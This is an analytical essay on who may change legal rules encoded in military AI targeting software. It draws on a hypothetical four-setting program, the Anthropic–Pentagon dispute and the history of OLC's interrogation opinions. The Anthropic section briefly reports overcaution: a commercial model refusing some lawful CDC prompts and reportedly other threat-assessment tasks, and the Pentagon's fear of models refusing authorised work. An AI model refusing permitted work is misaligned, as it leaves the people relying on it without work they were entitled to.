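# Who May Change the Legal Rules in Military AI: Wartime Legal Reinterpretation and Control over Encoded Limits

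## How legal limits on force reach a weapon's software

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how states and armed groups may fight. Much of it is set out in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. Anyone choosing targets must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects (distinction). They must not attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage (proportionality), and they must take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians (precautions). Before fielding a new weapon, governments must also assess whether their forces could use it lawfully. The United States never ratified the 1977 protocols, but it accepts distinction and proportionality as binding customary law and conducts its own legal reviews of weapons.

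Armed forces now express some legal limits on force in software. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that for decades some missiles have picked their own targets within limits that designers or operators fixed in advance. Newer programs rank people and buildings for possible attack. A legal limit expressed in software is an encoded rule. Somebody has to be able to change it, because enemies and the locations of hospitals change.

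The dispute over who may make such changes is older than the software. Governments at war have repeatedly reinterpreted the law, changing what their lawyers said it permitted, sometimes in secret, without changing its text. When the rules are encoded in software, someone can also produce the same result by editing a value, retraining a model or replacing a supplier. The United States has the fullest public record of wartime reinterpretation, so its institutions are the main case here.

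### From the treaty to the rules of engagement

Legal limits on force reach a weapon's software through four layers: the text of the law, the official interpretation of that text, the policy and rules of engagement that leaders issue under it, and the value or trained behaviour in the software.

American presidents make treaties with the Senate's consent, and Congress passes the statutes: authorisations to use force, the federal laws on murder and war crimes, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the armed forces. These texts are general. No treaty gives a figure for how certain an attacker must be or how many civilian deaths are excessive, and none lists the organisations whose members a state may treat as enemy fighters. Officials, nearly all of them in the executive branch, fill those gaps.

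According to *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, an essay in the newsletter Executive Functions, the President's duty to carry out the law includes a duty to interpret it, and the President's reading binds the whole branch. Presidents are busy and often not lawyers, so they typically delegate the task to the Attorney General, who by custom passes it to the Justice Department's small Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). Agency lawyers handle the remaining legal questions. In February 2025, President Trump put this hierarchy in writing in section 7 of his executive order *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). Under that section, the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General control all employees in their official duties, and no employee may advance a contrary reading as the position of the United States without permission. The order borrows its definition of "employees"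 from a civil service statute, so it seems not to cover uniformed officers, though they answer to the President as commander-in-chief in any case.

The Pentagon's General Counsel is its chief legal officer and issues the Law of War Manual, which contains the department's reading of the law, not the whole government's. Uniformed lawyers, called judge advocates, work closer to the fighting. A group of former judge advocates wrote in Just Security that about 5,000 serve on active duty and advise commanders on the limits that international and American law place on operations. Congress has forbidden Pentagon officials to interfere with that advice. *Can We Do This?* (Maurer 2026) quotes the department's directive on its law of war program, which requires qualified legal advisers and obliges the department's members to follow the law of war "during all armed conflicts, however characterized".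 This wording stops officials from escaping the rules by calling a war something else, but it does not stop them from expanding who counts as the enemy.

Policy comes next, mainly as rules of engagement, which are orders from military authorities on when and how forces may start or continue fighting. According to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's handbook on the subject, these rules may be stricter than the law, and often are for political or military reasons, but they may never permit what the law forbids. According to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a US Army handbook for military lawyers, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules. The edition then in force dated from 2005 and was mostly secret. Judge advocates help to draft rules of engagement, but commanders are responsible for them. Ordinary troops never see the full text. They get a short version,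 often on a pocket card, a practice that long predates putting legal limits into software.

The standing rules also treat loosening and tightening differently. A loosening change lets a force or a system do something it could not do before, while a tightening change only removes permissions. According to the Army chapter, the extra measures that the 2005 rules reserve to the President, the Secretary and the heads of the major combatant commands are generally permissive, while every measure delegated to lower commanders is restrictive. A lower commander who tightens rules that the Secretary approved must also report the change upwards. In a computer file, adding a name to a list takes the same few keystrokes as removing one, unless somebody builds in a difference.

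Less familiar groups act at the last layer. Lawyers in the military services review new weapons, and Pentagon Directive 3000.09 also requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons. Programmers, who may be soldiers or contractors, turn a written requirement into a value or a test in the code. Suppliers train and update the models, and some attach terms that forbid certain uses. Commanders and their staffs then choose values for a particular operation.

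How much the legal limits in software matter depends on who else is present when a strike takes place. The Army's Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026) published a diagram of two chains. In one, a report goes from the sensor to a legal check at the command post and then to the weapon. In the other, it goes straight from sensor to weapon. The accompanying article argues that Army leaders' legal training does not prepare them for large battles in which they would have no judge advocate at hand. Without a lawyer, either the leader must already know the limits or the software must contain them.

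### Why soldiers care what OLC thinks

OLC's influence comes from the standing of its advice, since it neither writes rules of engagement nor commands troops. In its *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), the office describes that advice as "controlling" for executive officials. It says it often works on new questions that courts are unlikely to resolve, where its answer may effectively be the last word. Targeting decisions are a clear example, because few of the people targeted ever get a hearing before an American judge.

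The same memorandum sets out the office's standards for itself. Its lawyers are to give their best understanding of the law, even when that frustrates the administration, rather than an advocate's defence of a plan. They are also to help the President reach lawful objectives, and to look for a lawful alternative when they find a proposal unlawful. They give great weight to the office's earlier opinions but may withdraw them. They presume that significant opinions should be public, with exceptions for classified material, law enforcement and confidential advice. Opinions on the use of force tend to be classified, and the agency that classified the material decides whether to release it. A reading of the law can therefore bind the whole executive branch even though the public, and most of the people who act on it, have never seen it.

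For soldiers, the more pressing matter is prosecution. They must obey orders, but they must refuse a patently illegal one, such as an order to murder a civilian. These duties conflict when the law is in dispute. *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* (Goldsmith, 2025) explains that an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) resolves the conflict in practice. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who headed the office in 2003 and 2004, takes the phrase "golden shield" from John Rizzo, a former CIA general counsel, who used it to describe such advice.

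Goldsmith gives several grounds for the protection. First, OLC exercises, by delegation, the President's power to determine the law for the executive branch. Second, under the doctrine of entrapment by estoppel, the government violates due process if it tells a person through an authorised official that an act is lawful and later prosecutes that person for it. Third, administrations have a shared interest in protecting people who relied on earlier opinions, because if one Justice Department prosecuted them, nobody would trust the next opinion, even a sound one. His main evidence is that Eric Holder, who condemned the CIA's interrogation program before he became Attorney General in 2009, promised once in office not to prosecute anyone who had acted "in good faith and within the scope of the legal guidance" from OLC.

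That is strong evidence of how the Justice Department behaves and weaker evidence of what a court would do, since a promise not to prosecute keeps the question out of court. Goldsmith doubts that the custom between administrations will fully survive President Trump's second term, though he thinks convictions would remain hard to win and expects pardons to make up for much of the lost protection. The protection also applies only against American prosecutors, and it does not settle whether the act was lawful. In the newspaper column *How Far Should Military Obedience Go?*, Huber, a retired Army Reserve colonel, insists that a lawyer's reassurance does not erase the duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order.

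Holder's promise covered conduct within the scope of the guidance, so a soldier who relies on software needs it to stay within that scope too. If an opinion covers only the armed wing of an organisation but the file lists the whole organisation, a soldier who follows the program's recommendation may be acting outside the opinion with no way of knowing it.

### Three forms of encoded rule

An encoded rule can be an explicit value, a written instruction or a trained behaviour. These forms differ in how easily a person can see what the rule is and notice that it has changed.

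A legal setting is an explicit value that people can read and edit, such as a list of protected places or a minimum certainty score. Comparing yesterday's settings file with today's immediately shows any change. Commercial military software already has features of this kind. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir claims that its MetaConstellation platform, which fuses data from satellites and other sensors, notifies operators when user-defined conditions are met.

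A written instruction is a sentence in ordinary language that someone gives to a language model, for example "do not recommend any vehicle parked beside a clinic". Anyone can read it, and it is as easy to edit as a setting, but its effect is harder to predict. The model's response to the words determines whether a dentist's office counts as a clinic or forty metres counts as "beside", and a newer model may respond differently to the same sentence.

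Software that learns its behaviour from data contains no written rule to read. Wood and colleagues describe how developers of decision-support programs moved from writing rules by hand to training on large amounts of data. Their example of a trained weapon is the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile. Its maker advertises deep learning on more than 800,000 image frames, so that the missile can capture fixed targets without an operator in an emergency. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would make between about four and nine hours of video, and ask whether that is enough. The software's criteria for identifying a tank are spread across the numerical weights that training produced. An engineer who wants to know how retraining changed those criteria has to test both versions, and will learn only about the cases in the tests.

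Most real systems will mix these forms, which makes it possible for a setting to stay fixed while its effect moves.

### A hypothetical program with four legal settings

A single invented example makes the mechanics easier to follow. Imagine a program that recommends vehicles as targets to a military staff. It does not fire anything. For each vehicle its sensors find, it estimates which organisation the vehicle belongs to and how certain that identification is, and it applies four legal settings:

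1. The groups that count as enemy forces.
2. The required certainty of identification, set at 0.95.
3. The number of expected civilian deaths above which a senior commander must approve a strike.
4. A list of protected places, such as hospitals and mosques.

The program recommends a vehicle only if its organisation is on the first list, the certainty is at least 0.95 and the vehicle is not at a protected place. If the expected civilian deaths exceed the third setting, the recommendation goes to the senior commander.

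Suppose the program attributes 100 vehicles to two organisations, each with a certainty of at least 0.95. Forty belong to an armed group that the United States is already fighting and that is on the list of enemy forces. The other 60 belong to a smuggling network in the same valley that is not on the list. Six of the armed group's vehicles are at protected places, so the program recommends the other 34 as targets. It recommends none of the smugglers' trucks, though soldiers could still fire on one in self-defence if its crew attacked them.

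Now OLC concludes in a classified opinion that the smuggling network works so closely with the armed group that its members count as enemy forces. The opinion removes a legal objection but orders nothing. The President relies on it to declare the network hostile, the command issues new rules of engagement, and a technician adds one name to the first setting. Ten of the smugglers' vehicles are at protected places, so the next run produces 84 recommendations, with no change to the treaties, the statutes or the code.

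In the terms of American rules of engagement, the smugglers became a "declared hostile force". For such a force, in the words of the Army chapter, the basis for attack "shifts from conduct to status". Soldiers need only identify a member, without seeing a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent, though members who are surrendering or disabled by wounds or sickness remain protected. A program like this one can apply a status test far more easily than a conduct test, because membership of a list is easy to encode. Maurer describes the recent American strikes on suspected drug boats as this kind of reclassification of criminal threats into military targets.

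The other three settings give no protection against this change. The certainty score measures whether a truck belongs to the smugglers. Even if it is right every time, it has no bearing on whether smugglers are lawful targets, which is a legal question. The new entry also adds misidentifications. If 95 in 100 vehicles scored at 0.95 belong to the named organisation, the staff should expect up to about two misidentifications among 34 recommendations and up to about four among 84.

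Reinterpretation is only one way to move the result, as changes at the four layers show:

| Layer | Who acts in the United States | A change that alters what the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the law | Congress; the President and Senate for treaties | Congress authorises force against another group, and officials add it to the first setting |
| Official interpretation | President, Attorney General, OLC, Pentagon General Counsel, judge advocates | OLC concludes that the smugglers count as enemy forces |
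| Policy and rules of engagement | President, Secretary of Defense, commanders | A commander lowers the third setting, so more strikes need senior approval |
| Software | Weapon reviewers, programmers, suppliers | A programmer changes 0.95 to 0.90, or a supplier retrains the model that produces the score |

Retraining is the hardest of these to notice. Suppose the old model gave a farm truck a score of 0.91 for belonging to the armed group, and the retrained model gives it 0.96. The second setting is still 0.95, and a lawyer who checks it will find it as approved, but the truck is now on the list of recommendations.

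A reader of the settings also can't tell who was entitled to change them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point, mostly with companies in mind, that an organisation's own controls can limit what an AI agent reaches but leave open under whose authority it acts. In the hypothetical program, the smugglers' name would look the same in the file if the President had never declared them hostile and a technician had added it after misreading a message.

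## Four answers to who may change the rules

People who argue over changes like the one that added the smugglers to the list of enemy forces fall into four camps. Presidents and Pentagon leaders say the decision belongs to the executive. Some critics want certain limits that the executive cannot change. A group of former government lawyers would let officials change the rules if several people review each change and the public can usually read the result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wants to keep limits of its own. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon shut it out of defence work as a "supply chain risk". Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes, as ETV Bharat reported in *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).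 Much of the recent argument comes from that dispute.

### The executive decides

President Trump stated the democratic argument bluntly in a social media post of February 2026, which Judge Rita Lin quotes in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF and the tremendous leaders I appoint", and accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Despite the post's insults, its argument is serious, because voters can replace a President who fights badly or unlawfully but have no vote on who runs an AI company.

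Somebody in the executive also has to interpret the law of war, because courts rarely do it in advance. *Principles to Guide the Office of Legal Counsel* (2004), by nineteen former OLC lawyers, including former heads Walter Dellinger, Dawn Johnsen and Randolph Moss, gives an early example. In 1793 Thomas Jefferson, writing for President Washington, asked the Supreme Court what American treaties required in the war between Britain and France. The justices declined, partly because the Constitution already lets the President ask the heads of departments for their opinions. The former OLC lawyers wrote to restrain the office, but they accept that it serves a "democratically elected President" whose views may properly influence how it reads the law where the law is open.

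A force also needs one reading of the law. Suppose the staff in the smugglers' valley used targeting programs from two suppliers, and one program still left smugglers' trucks out of its recommendations after the President had declared the network hostile. Which trucks the force attacked would then depend on which program an officer was using, even though the President had settled the question.

The Pentagon's main fear is that software will refuse to work in battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company "seeks to grant itself an operational veto", a claim that Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) quotes and disputes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that he had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. In court, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red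 lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

The evidence only partly supports this fear. Anthropic cannot see, alter or switch off Claude once it runs on the Pentagon's classified systems, and Judge Lin found that the government no longer disputes this. She also records one case of refusals, in 2025, when the ordinary commercial model rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports further refusals, over threat assessments and intercepted messages, but it is a partisan commentary that names the wrong judge as the author of the appeals court's majority opinion. None of this shows Claude refusing in combat, though it does show that trained behaviour can unintentionally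 block lawful work.

The better version of the argument concerns the next model. Judge Gregory Katsas said at the hearing that AI "three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". In his majority opinion he held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. He saw no need to find a bad motive, since the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* that his colleague Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". But her remark applies to every large language model, and the government has conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than its rivals. The Pentagon would have the same problem with a supplier that accepted all its terms and then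 retrained its model carelessly.

The remaining argument is speed. A new armed group can appear in a week, and Congress may take months to debate whether to fight it. Judges take this argument seriously too. When the appeals court declined in April 2026 to suspend the ban on Anthropic, it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Speed was a weaker justification for the ban itself, because Hegseth cited an urgent need to act at once but let the military keep using Claude for up to six months.

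Supporters of executive control accept some limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the President, concedes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Hegseth ordered the phrase "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so he also accepts that the use must be lawful. But executive lawyers decide first what is lawful, and on targeting their decision is usually final. If OLC adopts a looser reading of the law, the contracts permit more without being amended.

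### Some limits stay out of the executive's reach

Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post from the first days of the Anthropic dispute, makes this complaint. Its anonymous guest writers are not specialists in autonomous weapons, but they consulted an expert in national security law. As far as they know, Congress has passed no law specifically on such weapons. That leaves Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the kind of warfare, and the Pentagon, which applies the term, also wants the weapons.

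The writers' second objection would apply even if the directive were clearer. The Pentagon wrote the directive and can rewrite it, so a contract that promises only lawful use lets the Pentagon change the terms whenever it likes. The writers conclude that a contract restrains the Pentagon only if it hard-codes "some particular standard".

They worry most about losing soldiers who can refuse orders. Soldiers sometimes disobey an order to shoot protesters or begin a massacre, and rulers who fear this behave more cautiously. They write, "If there's a fully robotic force that automatically obeys orders, this check disappears." They don't count how often soldiers have refused, and rest the argument on rulers' fear of refusal. When a government reinterprets the law, this check is probably weaker than they suggest. A soldier whose government has an OLC opinion that the smugglers are enemy fighters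 has little reason to think the order patently illegal, and the opinion protects him if he obeys. A limit built into the program would still hold in that situation, where most soldiers would obey.

A statute and a technical design protect a limit in different ways. A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it, whoever the President's lawyers are, but those lawyers can interpret it narrowly or find an exception. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had been in force for more than twenty years when President George W. Bush's OLC concluded that he could order the bulk collection of phone and internet records without warrants. The government later moved the program under statute and court supervision, and according to the Astral Codex Ten writers, it ended only when Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act. Even the former OLC lawyers accept that a President may, very rarely, decline to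 follow a statute he considers unconstitutional. A limit built into the design is harder to avoid through legal argument. If the hypothetical program had a filter for protected places that no setting could switch off, a new legal opinion would not remove the filter, and someone would have to rebuild or replace the program.

The blog's writers also concede that some fully autonomous weapons are appropriate now, such as certain missile defences on Navy ships, and that the United States will plausibly have to develop many more. They add in a footnote that safeguards may at first have to forbid some lawful uses, because present law was not written with such systems in mind. Commanders would then sometimes be unable to do something the law allows, and people could die as a result.

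Congress could also write the procedure into law and leave the answer open. After the torture and surveillance scandals, Johnsen (2007) urged Congress to lead a public debate on the standards that should govern a President's lawyers. She proposed starting with the document that she and her former colleagues had drafted.

### Change the rules, but with several approvals and a record

The nineteen lawyers wrote their ten principles in December 2004, after OLC's first interrogation opinion had become public. All of them had worked in the office during Bill Clinton's presidency, though Johnsen later told the Senate that they drew on its "best nonpartisan traditions". They don't object to a change of legal interpretation as such. They want the lawyers to give their honest best reading of the law, and they propose working habits to make that likelier:

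- An agency should put its question in writing, as specifically as it can, and include its own best legal view.
- It should ask before it acts. Lawyers who give "advice" on something the government has already done come under strong pressure to defend it.
- At least two supervising deputies should clear the advice. The authors say that OLC has used this "two deputy rule" effectively at times.
- OLC should hear from every affected agency, which brings in expertise and helps to keep an opinion no broader than the question requires.
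- It may abandon an earlier opinion, but only after careful thought and with a detailed explanation.
- It should publish its opinions promptly unless there are strong reasons for delay or secrecy.

They are stricter in two situations. When the executive sets aside a statute on constitutional grounds, it should publish its reasons unless it has the most compelling need for secrecy. When the courts are unlikely to review an action, the lawyers should take more care and never treat "lawful" as meaning "likely to escape judicial condemnation". Targeting falls into this second group.

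If OLC had followed these habits with the smugglers, the Pentagon would have sent it a written question about one named network. Lawyers at the State Department and in the military services could have challenged the claim that smugglers and fighters work closely enough to count as one force. Two deputies would have had to agree to the opinion. Any of them might have narrowed it to the drivers who carry weapons for the armed group.

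These approvals may not be independent, because the two deputies have the same boss, and the lawyers say at the outset that the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) answers to the Attorney General and ultimately to the President. Nothing in the document binds a future administration, either. OLC did promise "candid, independent, and principled advice" in its 2010 memorandum. An earlier OLC memorandum, which survives in a web archive from 2009, has almost the same sentence and assigns a deputy and a junior lawyer to assess each request. Repeating the promise under successive administrations suggests that the office has at least accepted the standard, but a record of unwelcome advice would be stronger evidence of independence.

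The former OLC lawyers focused on legal opinions, and Blycha and colleagues apply a related idea to software that acts on legal authority. They propose an independent registry that would tie each AI system to an identified person or organisation that answers for it. The system would also carry a machine-readable legal instrument. Before each act, software would test the act against the instrument, and whoever held the authority could revoke it. In the smugglers' case, an auditor could use such a registry to find out whether the new entry came from the President's declaration or a technician's mistake. Blycha and colleagues list defence use among the design's limits and empirical validation among the open questions.

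Blycha and colleagues also want each instrument to apply the law "as in force at the time of the act", which is the opposite of hard-coding. Their list of what counts as law includes legislation, regulations and court decisions, and a classified OLC opinion is none of these. Whoever adapted the design for a military would have to decide whether such an opinion may loosen a rule, and that decision would matter more than the cryptography.

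This side's concessions are mostly about secrecy and time. The former OLC lawyers accept that some advice on classified and national security matters should stay confidential. They would also usually keep quiet about a refusal if the agency then dropped its plan, because agencies that expected exposure might stop asking for advice. They would consult other agencies "whenever time and circumstances permit", a phrase that a government at war could interpret very loosely. Johnsen has also warned critics to be precise, so that they do not weaken the legitimate powers of future Presidents.

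### The developer keeps its own limits

Anthropic's argument rests on a developer's knowledge of its product. A language model can produce results its makers did not intend, and the risk grows when it acts with little supervision. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the two restrictions came from the company's understanding of its models, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. An error could kill American soldiers or civilians, and Anthropic did not want to supply the model for such warfare.

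This argument is strongest for trained behaviour, where nobody can open a file and read the rule. The developer knows the training data and has run the most tests, but the Pentagon also tests models before deploying them and knows far more about combat. A developer's knowledge gives it good reason to warn a buyer, but the buyer can still go ahead. To justify refusing, Anthropic relies on its responsibility for what it sells. It has never offered a customer a model without a usage policy, and it says that giving up these two limits would "erode the very purpose" of its founding.

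The surveillance restriction rests only partly on a claim about reliability. Anthropic warned that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". The Astral Codex Ten writers give similar reasons, and the argument may well be right. But this is a judgement about what the law ought to be, and knowing a model's failure modes gives a company no special authority to make it.

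Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired officers, civil liberties groups and 149 former judges have supported Anthropic in court. In October 2026 MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported on a brief by 17 former national security officials, who argued that no company could keep a promise to build safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's decision, thought that a company's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under the statute, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. But the cases were about whether the government may punish a company for refusing its terms. A person can think the punishment unlawful and still believe that AI companies should have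 no say in how wars are fought. Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor.

Anthropic itself concedes a great deal. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he offered to help it move to another supplier. The company dropped most of its other restrictions during the talks, and its policy for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The two remaining limits are contract terms that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce, and it might never find out if the Pentagon broke them. In practice, the veto that Hegseth objected to would have depended on him complying voluntarily.

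### Which answers fit together

One system can combine most of these positions by applying them to different settings. In the hypothetical program, the President could decide that the smugglers are hostile, and two officials from different offices could be required to confirm that declaration before a technician adds the name. A statute could prevent all of them from changing the list of protected places, and the supplier could withhold a new model until it had passed agreed tests. The former OLC lawyers already combine executive control with shared review, since they leave the final decision to the President but ask him to reach it through a process that other people can inspect.

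Authority can also be divided by whether a change loosens or tightens the rules. American rules of engagement already let lower commanders tighten rules that only senior leaders may loosen. People who favour executive control can accept a second signature on loosening changes far more easily than on every change, and those who want fixed limits have little reason to object when a commander adds a clinic to the protected list.

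Developer limits also work alongside statutes, which might eventually replace them. If Congress enacted Anthropic's two restrictions, every supplier would work under the same rules and the Pentagon could no longer avoid them by switching vendors. Anthropic says it has supported state and federal legislation on AI safety. It would still have to decide what to do if Congress debated the restrictions and voted them down.

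The strongest claim for the executive is that the President's reading of the law is final and that nobody else may obstruct a use he calls lawful. This claim cannot be combined with the other answers. Under it, a statute means whatever his lawyers say it means, a reviewer who refuses to sign is insubordinate, and a supplier's limit is an attempt to command the army. The opposite extreme, a rule that no one can change, is equally incompatible with the other answers because it leaves a President or a reviewer nothing to do, even when the rule turns out to be wrong.

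### Where they part

The four camps disagree partly about values, such as how much to trust elected leaders. Much of their remaining disagreement depends on six questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

1. Do government lawyers hold firm under pressure? If they usually do, executive control is much safer than its critics fear. The surveillance program gives evidence for both sides, since OLC lawyers approved it and other Justice Department officials later threatened to resign over it.
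2. Does publicity correct them? The former OLC lawyers expect publication to discourage excessive claims of power. That expectation fails if a government can publish a bad opinion, endure the criticism and carry on, and it hardly applies to targeting if most opinions on force stay secret.
3. Can anyone safely fix a rule in advance? A flat ban on weapons that fire without a human decision would have caught the ship defences that even the critics accept. A rule with enough exceptions to avoid such mistakes may leave the executive as much room as it had before.
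4. Can software enforce approval? A program can refuse to accept a new name without two signatures. The same program may recommend different trucks after a supplier retrains the model, although nobody has touched the list.
5. What happens in an emergency? Any approval process that works in peacetime will at some point be too slow. The camps differ over who may declare the emergency, what it suspends and who ends it.
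6. Should a supplier have a say? Part of the answer depends on whether developers really know things about their models that the Pentagon cannot learn by testing. Part depends on competition, because Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns.

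## The interrogation memos of 2002 to 2009 and how they were undone

OLC's opinions on interrogation are the fullest evidence on whether government lawyers hold firm under pressure. Between 2002 and 2007 the office told the CIA and the Pentagon how harshly they could treat prisoners without breaking the federal law against torture. OLC changed its reading of the law's definition of torture twice in those years, although the definition itself stayed the same.

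The CIA was the first to request legal advice on interrogation. *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (Margolis, 2010) dates the request to April 2002, after the arrest of Abu Zubaydah, whom the agency described as one of al Qaeda's highest-ranking members. OLC answered on 1 August with two opinions signed by Jay Bybee, then head of the office, and a letter signed by John Yoo, the deputy who had done most of the drafting.

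### How "severe pain" came to mean organ failure

The torture statute makes it a crime for anyone acting with official authority outside the United States to commit an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on a person in his custody. Congress passed it to carry out the UN Convention Against Torture. The statute defines severe mental suffering in detail but does not define severe physical pain.

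Bybee (2002), in *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A*, began with dictionaries, which defined severe pain as pain that is hard to endure. He then found the phrase "severe pain" in federal statutes on health benefits. Those statutes define a medical emergency as a condition with symptoms so acute, "including severe pain", that a sensible layperson would expect a lack of immediate treatment to seriously endanger the patient's health, seriously impair bodily functions or cause an organ to fail. Bybee admitted that the subject was "substantially different" but thought the comparison helpful. He concluded that pain amounts to torture only at the level that ordinarily accompanies death, organ failure or serious impairment of body functions.

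The health statutes treat severe pain as a warning sign because the patient may have a failing organ and the hospital can't yet tell. Many people in severe pain, such as those with kidney stones, are nowhere near organ failure. Bybee reversed the statutes' reasoning by using organ failure as the measure of severe pain.

Bybee also narrowed the rest of the definition. Mental harm had to last "for months or even years". An interrogator broke the law only if severe pain was his precise objective. Knowing that his actions would cause it was not enough in theory, though Bybee conceded that a jury would probably infer the intent. An honest belief that no lasting mental harm would result was a complete defence, and an interrogator could support it by consulting experts or reading the professional literature beforehand.

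Bybee next invoked the President's power as commander-in-chief. He argued that Congress had not clearly said that the statute applied to wartime interrogations ordered by the President, so OLC should read it as not applying. If Congress had meant it to apply, he argued, the statute would be unconstitutional in those cases, because Congress could no more control the questioning of enemy fighters than the movement of troops. He concluded that the Justice Department could not prosecute. Critics quickly pointed out that he had ignored important Supreme Court precedent, most famously the steel seizure case of 1952, in which the Court rejected President Truman's claim that the Korean War let him take over steel mills without Congress's authority.

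Bybee's last argument was that an interrogator who broke a valid law might still plead self-defence or necessity, the excuse that he chose the lesser evil. The plea would be stronger if officials were more certain that a prisoner knew of an attack, and if the attack was likelier and deadlier. The Convention rules out any such excuse for torture, even in war. Bybee quoted that clause to argue that Israel's Supreme Court could not have considered certain methods torture, since it had left room for a necessity defence. He still thought Americans could raise the defence, because Congress had not excluded it in the statute.

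An official who doubted the organ-failure test could therefore rely on the President's power, and one who doubted that power could rely on necessity, so correcting the definition alone would not restore the limit.

Yoo's letter to the White House Counsel, Alberto Gonzales, extended the new reading to the Convention (Justice Department, 2002). When the United States ratified the Convention, it attached an understanding that defined torture in the terms the statute later used. Yoo therefore concluded that a method that complied with the statute could not violate the Convention. He added that no international court could review American conduct under it.

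### The techniques and the facts behind them

The second opinion, *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (Bybee, 2002), was classified. It applied the statute to the techniques the CIA wanted to use on Abu Zubaydah. One was waterboarding, in which interrogators strap a prisoner to a tilted board and pour water over a cloth on his face, so that he feels he is drowning.

The CIA's inspector general later reported that interrogators had waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times in August 2002, and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, 183 times in March 2003. These figures count single applications of water, and one session could include several. The inspector general also found that interrogators had used more water, and more often, than the CIA had described to OLC.

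That matters because the opinion covered only the facts that the CIA had supplied. Bybee warned the agency that his advice might not hold if they changed. In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published the summary of its study of the program and concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given the Justice Department inaccurate information. One example was Abu Zubaydah's rank. According to the committee, the CIA later decided that he had never been a member of al Qaeda. The agency disputed parts of the study. Even so, the lawyers had relied on a description that they could not check independently. A lawyer who approves a certainty threshold in targeting software similarly depends on engineers to tell her how the program calculates certainty.

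### The military opinion and the judge advocates

On 14 March 2003 Yoo signed the Justice Department's *Military Interrogation of Alien Unlawful Combatants Held Outside the United States* (2003), an 81-page opinion for the Pentagon. He concluded that the Fifth and Eighth Amendments did not protect enemy fighters held abroad, that federal criminal law did not apply to their interrogation, and that if it did, it would conflict with the President's command of the war. He also repeated the organ-failure test, as Reason's *The All-Powerful Commander in Chief* pointed out. The opinion applied to a whole class of prisoners in military hands, whereas the August opinions had answered questions that arose from one prisoner.

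The services' top judge advocates had already objected in writing in February and March 2003, when they commented on drafts of a Pentagon working group's report on interrogation that relied on OLC's reasoning. Major General Jack Rives of the Air Force warned that the harshest techniques looked like crimes under American law and the military's own code, and that courts might well reject OLC's view of the available defences. Major General Thomas Romig, the Army's judge advocate general, doubted that any court would accept the theory of presidential power, and warned that soldiers who followed orders could be prosecuted if courts rejected it. Brigadier General Kevin Sandkuhler of the Marine Corps noted that OLC did not represent the armed services and had left their criminal code out of its analysis. Rear Admiral Michael Lohr of the Navy asked whether the public would accept such practices even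 if they were technically legal.

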